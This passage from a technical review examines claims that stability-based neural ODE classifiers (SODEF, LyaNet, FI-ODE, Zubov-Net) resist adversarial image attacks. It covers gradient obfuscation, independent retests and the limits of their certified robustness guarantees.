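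Every classifier has decision boundaries, so basin boundaries alone don't make SODEF worse than other networks. Their distance from the features of real images matters, and the eigenvalues at the equilibria don't determine it. Extra equilibria can reduce this distance. For example, if every training image had its own equilibrium, boundaries would also run between images of the same class. Luo and colleagues criticize SODEF on similar grounds, arguing that an attacked image needs to return to the region of its class and that requiring it to return to its own clean features is unnecessarily rigid.

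### The reported gains

Kang and colleagues trained their main networks without adversarial training and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and 0.1 for the CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR limit seems to apply to normalized pixel values, which would make it about 5/255 on the usual scale. The table shows accuracy under this attack, followed by two figures for SODEF's lead over TisODE in percentage points, one stated in the paper's text and one implied by its results tables.

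| Dataset | No ODE | Neural ODE | TisODE | SODEF | Stated lead | Lead from tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.31% | 1.56% | 1.82% | 45.25% | 44.02 | 43.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.09% | 3.21% | 3.80% | 55.59% | 52.54 | 51.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.39% | 3.36% | 6.82% | 22.35% | 18.91 | 15.53 |

SODEF's stated leads over TisODE appear to have been calculated from different accuracies for TisODE, such as 1.23% on MNIST. The discrepancy is small except on CIFAR-100, and SODEF is far ahead with either set of accuracies. Clean accuracy is almost the same for all four networks.

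However, the attack was crude. Its step size of 0.1 equals the entire perturbation limit on the CIFAR datasets, so each pixel could only keep its original value or move to one end of the permitted range.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the flow and the final layer. It uses ten features and the linear field $f(h) = -CC^\top h$, where $C$ is a learned matrix. With the fixed final layer, this network kept 29.2% accuracy under PGD. Making that layer trainable reduced accuracy to 5.6%, while replacing the stable field with an unconstrained linear one reduced it to 18.8%. A network with the fixed layer and no ODE kept 20.5%. In this experiment, the fixed final layer contributed more to robustness than the stable field did.

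If $C$ has full rank, the stable linear field also has only one equilibrium, at zero. It draws the features of every class towards that point, so the 29.2% can't be due to separate equilibria for separate classes.

### How a solver can hide gradients

A year before SODEF, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that a stable neural ODE can appear robust because of gradient obfuscation. Their network, SONet, has a vector field that uses a weight matrix and its negative transpose. Without the activation function, such a field only rotates the state and so preserves distances. They add slight damping to prove stability but set it to zero in their experiments.

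SONet appeared highly robust on CIFAR-10. It kept 61.62% accuracy under 20-step PGD with $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255) without adversarial training. SOBlock, a version that replaces only the first layer of a residual network with a stable block, kept 62.35%. A comparable network trained with TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, kept 45.24%.

Huang and colleagues then changed the solver. The next table compares an ordinary neural ODE with SOBlock in a larger residual network, each trained separately with each solver.

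| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | Adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Neural ODE | Euler, fixed step | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural ODE | Adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Neural ODE | Adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

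A more accurate fixed-step solver also gave 0% for both networks. Without an adaptive solver, therefore, the stable design didn't protect the network, and the adaptive solver made even the ordinary neural ODE look fairly robust.

Their explanation is that the adaptive solver's steps change when an attack changes the image. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the solver's only intermediate stop moved from time 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations. If the gradient calculation treats the steps as fixed, it misses this effect and gives the gradient of a slightly different computation from the one that will process the altered image. A looser tolerance allows larger errors of this kind.

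Two other attacks confirmed that SONet and SOBlock were not robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces the classification loss with one based on the gap between class scores. SPSA estimates a direction from the loss at randomly altered images, so it needs no gradients from the network. SONet had 11.20% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 15.10% under SPSA, while SOBlock had 0% and 11.68%. The TRADES network had 39.77% and 65.97%.

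These results show that PGD overestimated robustness, but they don't fully establish why. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter should remove most of the errors in the step sizes, yet SOBlock still kept 63.87% under 20-step PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, and it defeated SOBlock completely. This suggests that the gradients were still useful and that PGD's loss function was part of the problem. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes tiny, but the gradient of the gap between the scores can still give a clear direction.

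### Signs of hidden gradients in SODEF

Kang and colleagues knew of this work and looked for the same problem in SODEF. They generated adversarial images on a residual network without an ODE and tested SODEF on them. SODEF's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 34%, compared with 55.59% under a direct PGD attack. An attacker who can see the whole network should do at least as well as one who attacks a substitute, so this suggests that the direct attack was failing. Kang and colleagues name hidden gradients as a possible cause, and point out that SODEF is still more accurate under the transferred attack than the other neural ODEs are under a direct one.

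In an appendix, they conclude that the ODE doesn't hide gradients, because the direct attack reduced accuracy to 29.2%, while two transferred attacks reduced it only to 43.9% and 51.3%. But this test used the small network with the linear field, so it doesn't rule out hidden gradients in the main network, where the transferred attack was stronger.

The running time provides further evidence. Kang and colleagues tested SODEF on CIFAR-10 under the attacks in AutoAttack, with an L2 limit of 0.5:

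| Running time $T$ | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.59% | 80.30% | 3.34% |
| 6 | 12.59% | 80.62% | 4.52% |
| 7 | 73.05% | 81.30% | 24.22% |
| 8 | 92.41% | 80.86% | 80.16% |
| 10 | 92.67% | 85.55% | 82.81% |

At $T = 5$, the setting behind the reported gains, AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 3.34%. The earlier PGD attack left accuracy at 55.59%, even though it could change the image by at least twice as much in the L2 norm. The PGD result is therefore weak evidence of SODEF's robustness at that running time.

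Between $T = 6$ and $T = 8$, accuracy under Auto-PGD jumps by 80 points. Kang and colleagues take such results as evidence that a longer run gives perturbations more time to fade. But accuracy under Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, hardly changes, and it should have risen too if the network had become so much more robust. From $T = 8$ on, Square Attack finds more adversarial images than Auto-PGD, which is a typical sign that the gradients are misleading. A similar jump appears on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 4.33% at $T = 6$ to 78.80% at $T = 8$.

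Adaptive steps are probably not the main reason gradient attacks fail against SODEF. With Euler's method and a fixed step of 0.05, the network kept 70.22% accuracy under FGSM, slightly more than the 68.05% with the adaptive solver. The flow itself may be enough to defeat a gradient attack, because a flow that shrinks perturbations shrinks gradients by the same factor. In the example with two equilibria, starting from 0.8, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ at time 5 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at time 10, even though the boundary is only 0.8 away. PGD with a limit on each pixel uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would still work if it were exact, but rounding and solver errors can easily be larger than the gradient.

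### The independent retest

Kang and colleagues also combined SODEF with adversarial training. They took a network trained with TRADES, kept its feature extractor fixed and replaced its last layer with SODEF. This appeared to improve CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at $\epsilon = 8/255$, and from 59.42% to 67.75% with an L2 limit of 0.5.

In the results for separate attacks at $\epsilon = 8/255$, adding SODEF raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points under the three gradient attacks but by only 3 points under Square Attack.

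Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested this combination with the original code and published weights. They attacked the TRADES network alone and then tested the combination on the resulting images. This is a natural attack because both networks share a feature extractor, so a change that moves the features far enough to fool one may also fool the other.

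Kang and colleagues had tried a transfer attack of this kind with AutoAttack, but by default AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the prediction. Because the TRADES network is fairly robust, most of the transferred images were unaltered. AutoAttack also doesn't increase the network's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one, so even its successful images may transfer badly. Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps with three losses and kept the altered images whether or not they fooled the TRADES network. They counted the attack on an image as successful if any of its altered versions fooled SODEF.

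The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Limit | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The apparent improvement disappears, and the network does slightly worse with SODEF than without it. The differences of 0.9 and 1.7 points correspond to 9 and 17 images, so they are better evidence that SODEF doesn't help than that it does harm. The results were similar for a larger network. Kang and colleagues had reported 71.28% with SODEF, but Croce and colleagues found 64.20%, compared with 66.56% for the network alone. SODEF also doubled classification time.

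Croce and colleagues report figures only for the adversarially trained versions, not for the networks that reportedly outperformed TisODE. The best available evidence on those networks comes from Kang and colleagues' own transfer and AutoAttack results.

### Later designs

Several later methods try to close the gaps in the stability argument. FxTS-Net (Luo et al., 2025) aims to make the state converge within a fixed time instead of as time goes to infinity. ASODE (2022) extends SODEF to vector fields that change over time.

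Luo and colleagues' newer method, Zubov-Net, tries to align the basins with the predicted classes. It learns a convex function $V_i$ for each class, which is zero at that class's equilibrium $c_i$ and positive elsewhere, and sets

$$W_i(h) = 1 - e^{-V_i(h)}.$$

The network predicts the class with the smallest $W_i$ at time $T$. By a theorem of Vladimir Zubov, the region where $W_i < 1$ is exactly the basin of $c_i$ if $W_i$ falls along trajectories at a prescribed rate and approaches 1 at the basin's edge. Training penalizes deviations from that rate and pushes the regions of different classes apart.

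Luo and colleagues derive a certified radius for attacks on the image, assuming that the penalty for deviations is exactly zero. The penalty can't be zero when there are two or more classes. By the paper's Proposition 4, a zero penalty would make the classes' regions disjoint, but $V_i$ is finite at every state, so $W_i$ is below 1 everywhere and each class's region is the whole state space. The certificate is also too weak, because it guarantees only that the attacked state ends with $W_y < 1$ for the correct class $y$, which is true of every state and doesn't determine which $W_i$ is smallest.

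The penalty might still improve robustness in practice, but most of the attacks in the paper are too weak to test this. An ordinary residual network with no defence keeps 52.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the paper's 10-step PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$, and 51.97% at $16/255$. Single-step FGSM is more effective, leaving 39.66%. Jitter, another iterative gradient attack, is the strongest of the five in the main comparison. At $\epsilon = 16/255$ it leaves 20.02% for SODEF, 22.14% for FxTS-Net and 37.78% for Zubov-Net.

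Under AutoAttack at the same limit, Zubov-Net's accuracy falls from 37.78% to 6.84%, compared with 4.32% for *LyaNet*, so the earlier figure greatly overstated its robustness. Luo and colleagues don't include SODEF or FxTS-Net in this test. Zubov-Net reaches 25.81% when trained with TRADES, but the best of three adversarial training methods reaches 25.13% without Zubov-Net, so almost all of the robustness to AutoAttack comes from adversarial training.

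## Lyapunov functions built from the class label

In SODEF, the flow pulls a state towards an equilibrium, and a separate final layer maps that equilibrium to a class. *LyaNet* combines the two by using the classification loss as the Lyapunov function. If the loss for the correct label falls at every state, the flow leads to the correct classification from any starting point. *LyaNet* trains for this property but does not prove that it holds. A successor, FI-ODE, proves a version of it for individual test images.

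### The loss as a Lyapunov function

For an image $x$ with label $y$, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues set

$$V_y(h) = \mathrm{CE}(\psi(h), y),$$

where $\psi$ is the output layer and CE the cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ if the network gives the correct class probability $p$. Their stability requirement, $dV/dt \le -\kappa V$, then becomes the decrease condition

$$\nabla V_y(h)\cdot f(h, x, t) \;\le\; -\kappa\, V_y(h).$$

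The network runs until time 1, so along a trajectory that satisfies this condition, the loss shrinks at least by the factor $e^{-\kappa}$.

The prediction is certainly correct if $p$ exceeds one half, which means a loss below $\ln 2 = 0.693$. A network that starts by giving ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.303$, so any $\kappa$ above 1.20 is enough to guarantee a correct prediction. With 100 classes, $\kappa$ must exceed 1.89.

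Cross-entropy is an unusual Lyapunov function because it approaches zero only as the scores go to infinity. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues therefore subtract a tiny constant and replace negative values with zero. They claim in Lemma 1 that this modified loss lies between two multiples of the distance to a single state. This is wrong, because the modified loss is zero throughout a region of very confident states, or nowhere if the state can't reach that level of confidence. The state therefore need not converge to one equilibrium. But the loss's exponential decrease doesn't depend on the lemma, and that decrease is enough for classification.

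### Training on violations

Training penalizes violations of the decrease condition:

$$\ell(x, y, h, t) = \max\{0,\; \nabla V_y(h)\cdot f(h, x, t) + \kappa V_y(h)\}.$$

The Lyapunov loss averages this penalty over the training images and over time along each image's trajectory. If the average is zero, the condition holds at every point on those trajectories, so each image's loss falls exponentially over time.

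Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues minimize the penalty in two ways. Their Monte Carlo method evaluates the penalty at random states drawn from a box or ball and random times between 0 and 1. It never solves the differential equation during training, and 500 samples were enough for a state with 100 dimensions. For much larger states, a path-integral method follows the trajectory in discrete steps and requires the loss to fall by a fixed fraction at each step. To simplify both algorithms, they start every trajectory at $h(0) = 0$, so the image affects the trajectory only through the vector field.

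The Monte Carlo objective is not in general an upper bound on the Lyapunov loss, although the appendix describes it as one. Violations confined to a thin tube around a trajectory can account for most of the average along that trajectory but add almost nothing to the average over the box.

### The robustness theorem

Theorem 3 concerns an attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. It assumes that the network classifies the clean image correctly, that the decrease condition holds with rate $\kappa$, and that $e^{-\kappa}V_y(h(0)) \le \delta$. It also assumes a constant $L$ that limits how much the attack can change the speed at which the loss falls. The prediction then stays correct if

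$$\delta \;\le\; \ln 2 - \frac{L\epsilon}{\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\kappa}\right).$$

The proof compares the vector fields for the clean and attacked images at the same state. They change $V_y$ at rates that differ by at most $L\epsilon$, so along the attacked trajectory

$$\frac{dV_y}{dt} \le -\kappa V_y + L\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_y(h(1)) \le e^{-\kappa}V_y(h(0)) + \frac{L\epsilon}{\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\kappa}\right).$$

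The attack increases the loss at a limited rate while the flow decreases it, and the two effects balance when the loss is near $L\epsilon/\kappa$. If the right-hand side is below $\ln 2$, the correct class keeps a probability above one half.

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues equate $\delta$ with the clean image's final loss and conclude that more accurate networks get stronger guarantees. But the proof requires $\delta$ to be at least $e^{-\kappa}V_y(h(0))$, even if the clean image's final loss is much lower. When every trajectory starts with equal class probabilities, this lower bound is the same for all images.

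The constant $L$ is the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for the loss as a function of the state and one for the vector field as a function of the image. $L$ depends on the choice of norm, although the paper treats that choice as arbitrary because all norms in finite dimensions are equivalent. With $\kappa = 2$ and ten classes, the theorem applies at $\epsilon = 8/255$ if $L$ is at most 28. The cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant of up to $\sqrt2$, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of $\epsilon$ in each has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3072}\,\epsilon$. A vector field with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L2 norm can therefore have an $L$ of $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 78$, in which case the theorem covers attacks only up to about 2.9/255.

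### What training leaves unproved

The proof uses the decrease condition at the states that the attacked trajectory visits. A Lyapunov loss of zero establishes it only on the clean trajectories of training images, and the difference can be decisive. Suppose there are two classes, and let $z$ be the lead of the correct class's score, starting at zero. For the clean image, let

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2 + 10\,(z - 2t).$$

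The clean trajectory is $z = 2t$. Along it, the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ satisfies the decrease condition with $\kappa = 1.4$, so this image's Lyapunov loss is zero. If an attack lowers the vector field by 0.001 everywhere, the theorem's formula bounds the final loss by 0.17. But the factor of 10 amplifies the deviation from $z = 2t$, and the trajectory ends at $z = -0.20$, so the image is misclassified.

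The table lists what the guarantee needs and what is known about a trained *LyaNet*.

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| The network classifies the clean image correctly | Easy to check by running the network |
| The attack doesn't change the starting state | True by design, since every trajectory starts at zero |
| The decrease condition holds wherever an attacked trajectory can go | Training encourages it at sampled states, with no check afterwards |
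| $L$ is small enough for the attack size | Training doesn't limit $L$, and the paper gives no value for it |
| The solver follows the exact solution | Assumed |

*LyaNet* therefore has a robustness theorem but no certified accuracy. The evidence for its robustness comes from PGD attacks with ten steps of size 2/255. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report test errors, which the next table converts to accuracies. Both networks use a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, to set the vector field from the image, and the *LyaNet* rows use Monte Carlo training.

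| Dataset | Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 | PGD, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Neural ODE | 91.34% | 22.10% | 70.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | *LyaNet* | 92.10% | 53.67% | 74.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE | 81.50% | 24.30% | 61.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | *LyaNet* | 82.78% | 41.03% | 61.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural ODE | 58.43% | 7.23% | 18.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | *LyaNet* | 58.93% | 8.92% | 18.09% |

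The gains are large when the attack limits the change to each pixel and the dataset has ten classes, and they require no adversarial training and do not reduce clean accuracy. The gain is less than a point under the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, and small under either attack on CIFAR-100. Two of *LyaNet*'s three figures for CIFAR-100 match those of a plain ResNet-18 to the last digit, which may be a copying error.

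Path-integral training didn't help against the attack that limits the change to each pixel. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.97%, compared with 11.21% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the method's coarse time steps break the continuous-time condition. On CIFAR-100, both methods did make the loss fall earlier in the solver's run, so stopping the solver early would harm the prediction less.

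### Forward invariance as a certificate

A set of states is forward invariant if no trajectory in it ever leaves. *FI-ODE* (Yujia Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022; not the Huang of the SONet study) applies this to the set of states at which the correct class has the highest score. If no trajectory can leave that set, even under attack, the prediction is certified.

A continuous trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. Showing that the vector field points inwards at every boundary point therefore proves that trajectories starting in the set stay there, without computing a trajectory or bounding its growth over time. *LyaNet*'s theorem, by contrast, requires a condition to hold throughout the region that an attacked trajectory might visit.

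This is practical only if the boundary is finite in extent, which it isn't with ordinary scores because two classes can tie at any value. Huang and colleagues therefore make the state a list of class probabilities, which are non-negative and add up to 1. After the network outputs a velocity, a small optimization step replaces it with the nearest one that keeps the probabilities valid. The class velocities must add up to zero, and the velocity of class $i$ can't be below $-\alpha(h_i)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, so a probability that has reached zero can't fall further.

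Every image starts with equal probabilities for all classes. This point lies on the boundary of every class's region, and the image affects the result only through the vector field. The Lyapunov function is

$$V_y(h) = 1 - \big(h_y - \max_{i \ne y} h_i\big).$$

$V_y$ is 0 when the correct class $y$ has all the probability and 1 when it ties with the runner-up $i$. At such a tie, $V_y$ falls if the probability of $y$ grows faster than that of $i$. If several classes tie for second place, this has to hold for each of them.

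The attack enters through a Lipschitz constant. If the vector field has constant $L_f$ with respect to the image, an attack of L2 norm $\epsilon$ changes the velocity vector by at most $L_f\epsilon$, and the difference between two of its entries by at most $\sqrt2\,L_f\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 3 therefore requires of the clean image that

$$f_y(h, x) - f_i(h, x) \;\ge\; \sqrt2\, L_f\,\epsilon \quad \text{at every boundary point } h.$$

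A strict inequality also rules out remaining on a tie. The network's orthogonal layers make $L_f = 1$. The correction step doesn't raise this constant, because for a fixed state it moves each proposed velocity to the nearest point of a fixed convex set, which never increases the distance between two velocities. At $\epsilon = 0.141$, the correct class's velocity must therefore lead by 0.20.

### Checking every boundary point

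A computer can check only finitely many points, so the procedure has to cover the gaps between them. Huang and colleagues use a grid of boundary points whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/N$. They prove that each boundary point is within $1/N$ of some grid point in every coordinate. With ten classes, the two points are at most $\sqrt{10}/N$ apart in the L2 norm. If the vector field has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, the lead in velocity can change by at most $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt{10}/N$ between the two points. The lead at each grid point therefore has to exceed the amount needed for the attack by at least this much.

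The table shows how finer grids affect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The values in the third column are calculated from the formula and are in addition to the 0.20 needed for the attack.

| $N$ | Grid points | Extra lead to cover gaps | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 367,000 | 0.22 | 0% |
| 30 | 5.5 million | 0.15 | 27.40% |
| 40 | 41.3 million | 0.11 | 33.46% |

CROWN, a verifier that computes linear bounds over a small box around each grid point, covers the gaps more tightly. With CROWN and $N = 40$, certified accuracy rises to 42.27%, but the time rises from 2.8 to 240 seconds, apparently per image. At that rate, the full test set would take 28 days on one graphics card.

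The 33.46% from Lipschitz bounds is also less reliable. Huang and colleagues say that the orthogonal layers give the dynamics a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state, but the lower limits in the correction step depend on the state. Their $\alpha$ has a slope of about 2, so a velocity at its limit can change about twice as fast as the probability. The CROWN version avoids this problem by propagating its bounds through the correction step.

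Unlike GAINS, the certificate doesn't cover the solver, whose finite steps could jump across a boundary that the exact trajectory never crosses.

### Certified results and their cost

Huang and colleagues adapt *LyaNet*'s training so that certification can succeed. They limit the Lipschitz constants and change where they sample states. For the first ten epochs, or passes through the training set, they draw 512 states per image from the whole space of probabilities. Over the next 50 epochs, they gradually shift the samples into the correct class's region.

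All limits in the next table are L2 norms. MonDEQ, the comparison network on MNIST, outputs the equilibrium of a single repeated layer. The attack is AutoAttack for FI-ODE and its variants, and PGD for MonDEQ.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | MonDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 94.42% | 83.09% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 99.09% | 95.75% |
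| MNIST, 0.2 | MonDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60% | 93.09% | 50.56% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35% | 98.83% | 81.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Without Lyapunov training | 69.05% | 56.94% | 16.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | *LyaNet* training, Lipschitz limit | 73.15% | 64.87% | 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | *LyaNet* training, new sampling | 82.83% | 74.81% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34% | 67.45% | 42.27% |

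Lyapunov training accounts for most of the increase in certified accuracy from 16.81% to 42.27%. The new sampling adds less than a point of certified accuracy but 5 points of clean accuracy. Without the Lipschitz limit, the network has the highest accuracy under attack in the CIFAR-10 comparison but a certified accuracy of zero. Limiting the Lipschitz constant lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points. The true robust accuracy of the full method could be anywhere between 42.27% and 67.45%.

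FI-ODE isn't clearly the best method on MNIST at the smaller limit. An analysis of MonDEQ that takes more computation certified 99 of 100 test images at that limit, so MonDEQ's certified accuracy is above 94% with 95% confidence.

The perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, 0.141 is 36/255, or an average change of about 0.65 brightness steps per pixel value if the attack is spread evenly over the image. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm 12 times as large. GAINS certified most MNIST images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which can have an L2 norm of 2.8, 28 times FI-ODE's smaller limit.

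The number of classes is a harder obstacle, because the boundary has two dimensions fewer than there are classes and the grid grows extremely fast as classes are added. With 100 classes and $N = 40$, the grid has more than $10^{27}$ points even counting only those that split the probability equally among 40 classes. Each point would also have to cover a larger gap, because the L2 distance to the nearest grid point can grow with the square root of the number of classes.

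In FI-ODE's main experiment, a neural network steers a simulated segway with only three state dimensions. The safe set is a region around the segway's upright position. Ordinary *LyaNet* training kept 90.2% of trajectories in the set with the correct physical parameters, but only 52.6% when an attacker could change each parameter by up to 2%. Huang and colleagues could not certify this controller even with the correct parameters. With adversarial training and better sampling, all 1,000 test trajectories stayed in the set under attack, and certification succeeded. Certification took 3.1 seconds for fixed parameters and 55 minutes for the whole range of parameters.

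### Learning the regions with Zubov's equation

FI-ODE chooses each class's region in advance, while the Zubov-Net of Luo and colleagues learns the regions together with the vector field. For the function $W$ of a class with equilibrium $c$, Zubov's equation is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\Phi(h)\,\big(1 - W(h)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is zero at $c$ and positive elsewhere. Luo and colleagues use the squared distance to the nearest equilibrium for $\Phi$. An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to fall along trajectories, and its level sets may cover only a small part of the basin. The factor $1 - W$ also makes the rate of fall vanish at the basin's edge, where $W$ reaches 1.

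An exact solution exists for the example

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + h^3,$$

in which every state between $-1$ and $1$ moves to zero. With $\Phi = 2h^2$, the solution is $W = h^2$, since $dW/dt = 2h(-h + h^3) = -2h^2(1 - h^2)$. The region where $W < 1$ is exactly the basin. For Zubov-Net's $W = 1 - e^{-V}$, this means $V = -\ln(1 - h^2)$, which becomes infinite at the edge, whereas the network's $V$ is always finite.

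All of Luo and colleagues' guarantees assume that the consistency loss, the penalty for deviating from this equation, is exactly zero, which is impossible with two or more classes. Under that assumption, they prove that the learned regions equal the basins and that a trajectory which ends in the correct region was in it throughout. Their certified radius is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{1 - W_y(h(0))}{L_\phi L_W},$$

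where $L_\phi$ and $L_W$ are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of $W_y$. The formula measures how far the clean features are from the edge of the region and divides by how fast an attack can move them there.

In theory, the consistency loss is the largest violation of Zubov's equation anywhere in each region, but training instead adds up violations at points along each trajectory, which it divides into ten intervals, and at nearby points found by taking five gradient steps towards larger violations. The penalty that pushes the regions apart uses sampled boundary points. To obtain a certificate from a trained network, one could choose a level below 1, such as 0.9, and prove that $W_y$ falls everywhere on the boundary of the region $W_y < 0.9$ and that the correct class has the smallest $W$ throughout that region. This would require checking every boundary point, as in FI-ODE.

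The experiments suggest that fitting Zubov's equation has a modest effect. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over five kinds of image corruption and five attacks with $\epsilon = 8/255$ is 67.05% with the full method, 65.69% without the consistency loss, and 64.53% with only the classification losses. In a version without the separation penalty, Luo and colleagues also tried requiring $W$ to fall at least as fast as the equation prescribes, instead of exactly as fast. On average, $W$ then fell twice as fast along trajectories, but average accuracy dropped from 65.72% to 64.33%, so stronger attraction did not make the network more robust in that test.

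At $\epsilon = 16/255$, Square Attack reduces Zubov-Net's accuracy to 24.91%, and images made to fool other networks reduce it to 23.11%. The best gradient attack in the main comparison reduces it only to 37.78%, which suggests that the gradients are misleading, as similar evidence did for SODEF. The adaptive solver is probably not the cause, because average accuracy in the ablation tests is almost as high with fixed Euler steps (65.30%).

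Under AutoAttack, Zubov-Net keeps 6.84% accuracy, compared with 3.31% for a network that guarantees stability by correcting its vector field at every state so that a learned Lyapunov function always decreases. This second network meets the decrease condition without relying on a penalty, but it draws all classes towards a single equilibrium, so its stability has little to do with which class it predicts.

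### Penalizing growth over a finite time

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) takes a more local approach by penalizing large finite-time Lyapunov exponents in the early phase of the run. Such an exponent is the average exponential rate at which an infinitesimal change in the starting state grows by time $T$, in the direction where it grows most.

As in recurrent spiking networks, a negative exponent gives no radius. In the earlier example $dh/dt = h - h^3$, the boundary between the two basins is at zero. For a state that starts at 0.05, the exponent at time 5 is $-0.21$, so a tiny change shrinks to about a third of its size. But lowering the starting state by slightly more than 0.05 puts it in the other basin, and it ends up near $-1$ instead of $1$.

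## When a bound on the state or spikes fixes the predicted class

A classifier changes its prediction only when another class's score exceeds that of the originally predicted class. Proving that an attack fails therefore requires comparing a bound on the final state or the output spikes with the gap between the top two scores for the image. For a linear final layer, this comparison takes one line of algebra.

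### The margin rule

Let class $k$ have the score $c_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the final state and $c_k$ is the class's row of weights in the final layer. On the clean image, class $j$ leads class $k$ by a gap $g_{jk}$. If an attack moves the final state from $h$ to $\tilde h$, a distance of at most $r$, the new gap is

$$\tilde g_{jk} = g_{jk} + (c_j - c_k)\cdot(\tilde h - h) \;\ge\; g_{jk} - \|c_j - c_k\|\, r.$$

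Class $j$ still scores higher than class $k$ if $g_{jk} > \|c_j - c_k\|\, r$, and the prediction is guaranteed to stay $j$ if this holds for every other class $k$.

Suppose two classes have $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0, 1)$, so that $\|c_1 - c_2\| = 1.41$. For the rotating system in the section on neural ODEs, Grönwall's bound gave $r = 2.01$ and the contraction bound gave $r = 0.037$. The gap therefore has to exceed 2.84 with Grönwall's bound and 0.052 with the contraction bound. If the final state is $(3, 1)$, the gap is 2, and only the contraction bound certifies the prediction.

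If only $r$ is known, the rule can't be improved, because the state $(2, 2)$ is 1.41 away from $(3, 1)$ and gives a tie. A much larger movement can still leave the predicted class unchanged. The state $(13, 11)$ is 14.1 away from $(3, 1)$, and the gap is still 2.

The norm in the rule has to match the bound. Neuman and colleagues bound the largest shift of any spike time, so the rule uses the sum of the absolute entries of $c_j - c_k$ instead of the Euclidean norm. With an encoder that copies the image, their bound is 0.031 time units at $\epsilon = 8/255$. If the last layer has 100 neurons and the weights for two classes differ by 0.1 at each, the sum is 10, and the perturbation cannot reverse a gap above 0.31 between the two classes.

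For a neural ODE whose encoder has Lipschitz constant $L_\phi$, the rule gives a certified radius for attacks on the image:

$$\|\delta\| \;<\; \min_{k \ne j}\; \frac{g_{jk}}{\|c_j - c_k\|\; L_\phi\; e^{\mu T}}.$$

De Marinis and colleagues could have computed a certified accuracy by counting the correctly classified test images whose radius exceeds $\epsilon$. An attack that changes each of 784 pixels by 0.04 has an L2 norm of 1.12. Their final layer has a spectral norm of 1, so $\|c_j - c_k\|$ can be as large as 1.41. Even if neither the encoder nor the flow amplified the attack, an image could need a gap of 1.12 × 1.41 = 1.58 between the scores of classes $j$ and $k$ to be certified.

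### Why shrinkage alone proves little

The radius depends on the ratio of the gap to the growth factor, and a flow can shrink both. Under $dz/dt = -z$, all states and the distances between them shrink by the factor $e^{-T}$. If the final layer has no bias terms, the gap shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the trajectory of the state that starts at $(3, 1)$.

| Running time | Gap | Allowed final movement | Shrinkage factor | Certified starting perturbation |
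|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.520 | 0.368 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0095 | 0.0067 | 1.414 |

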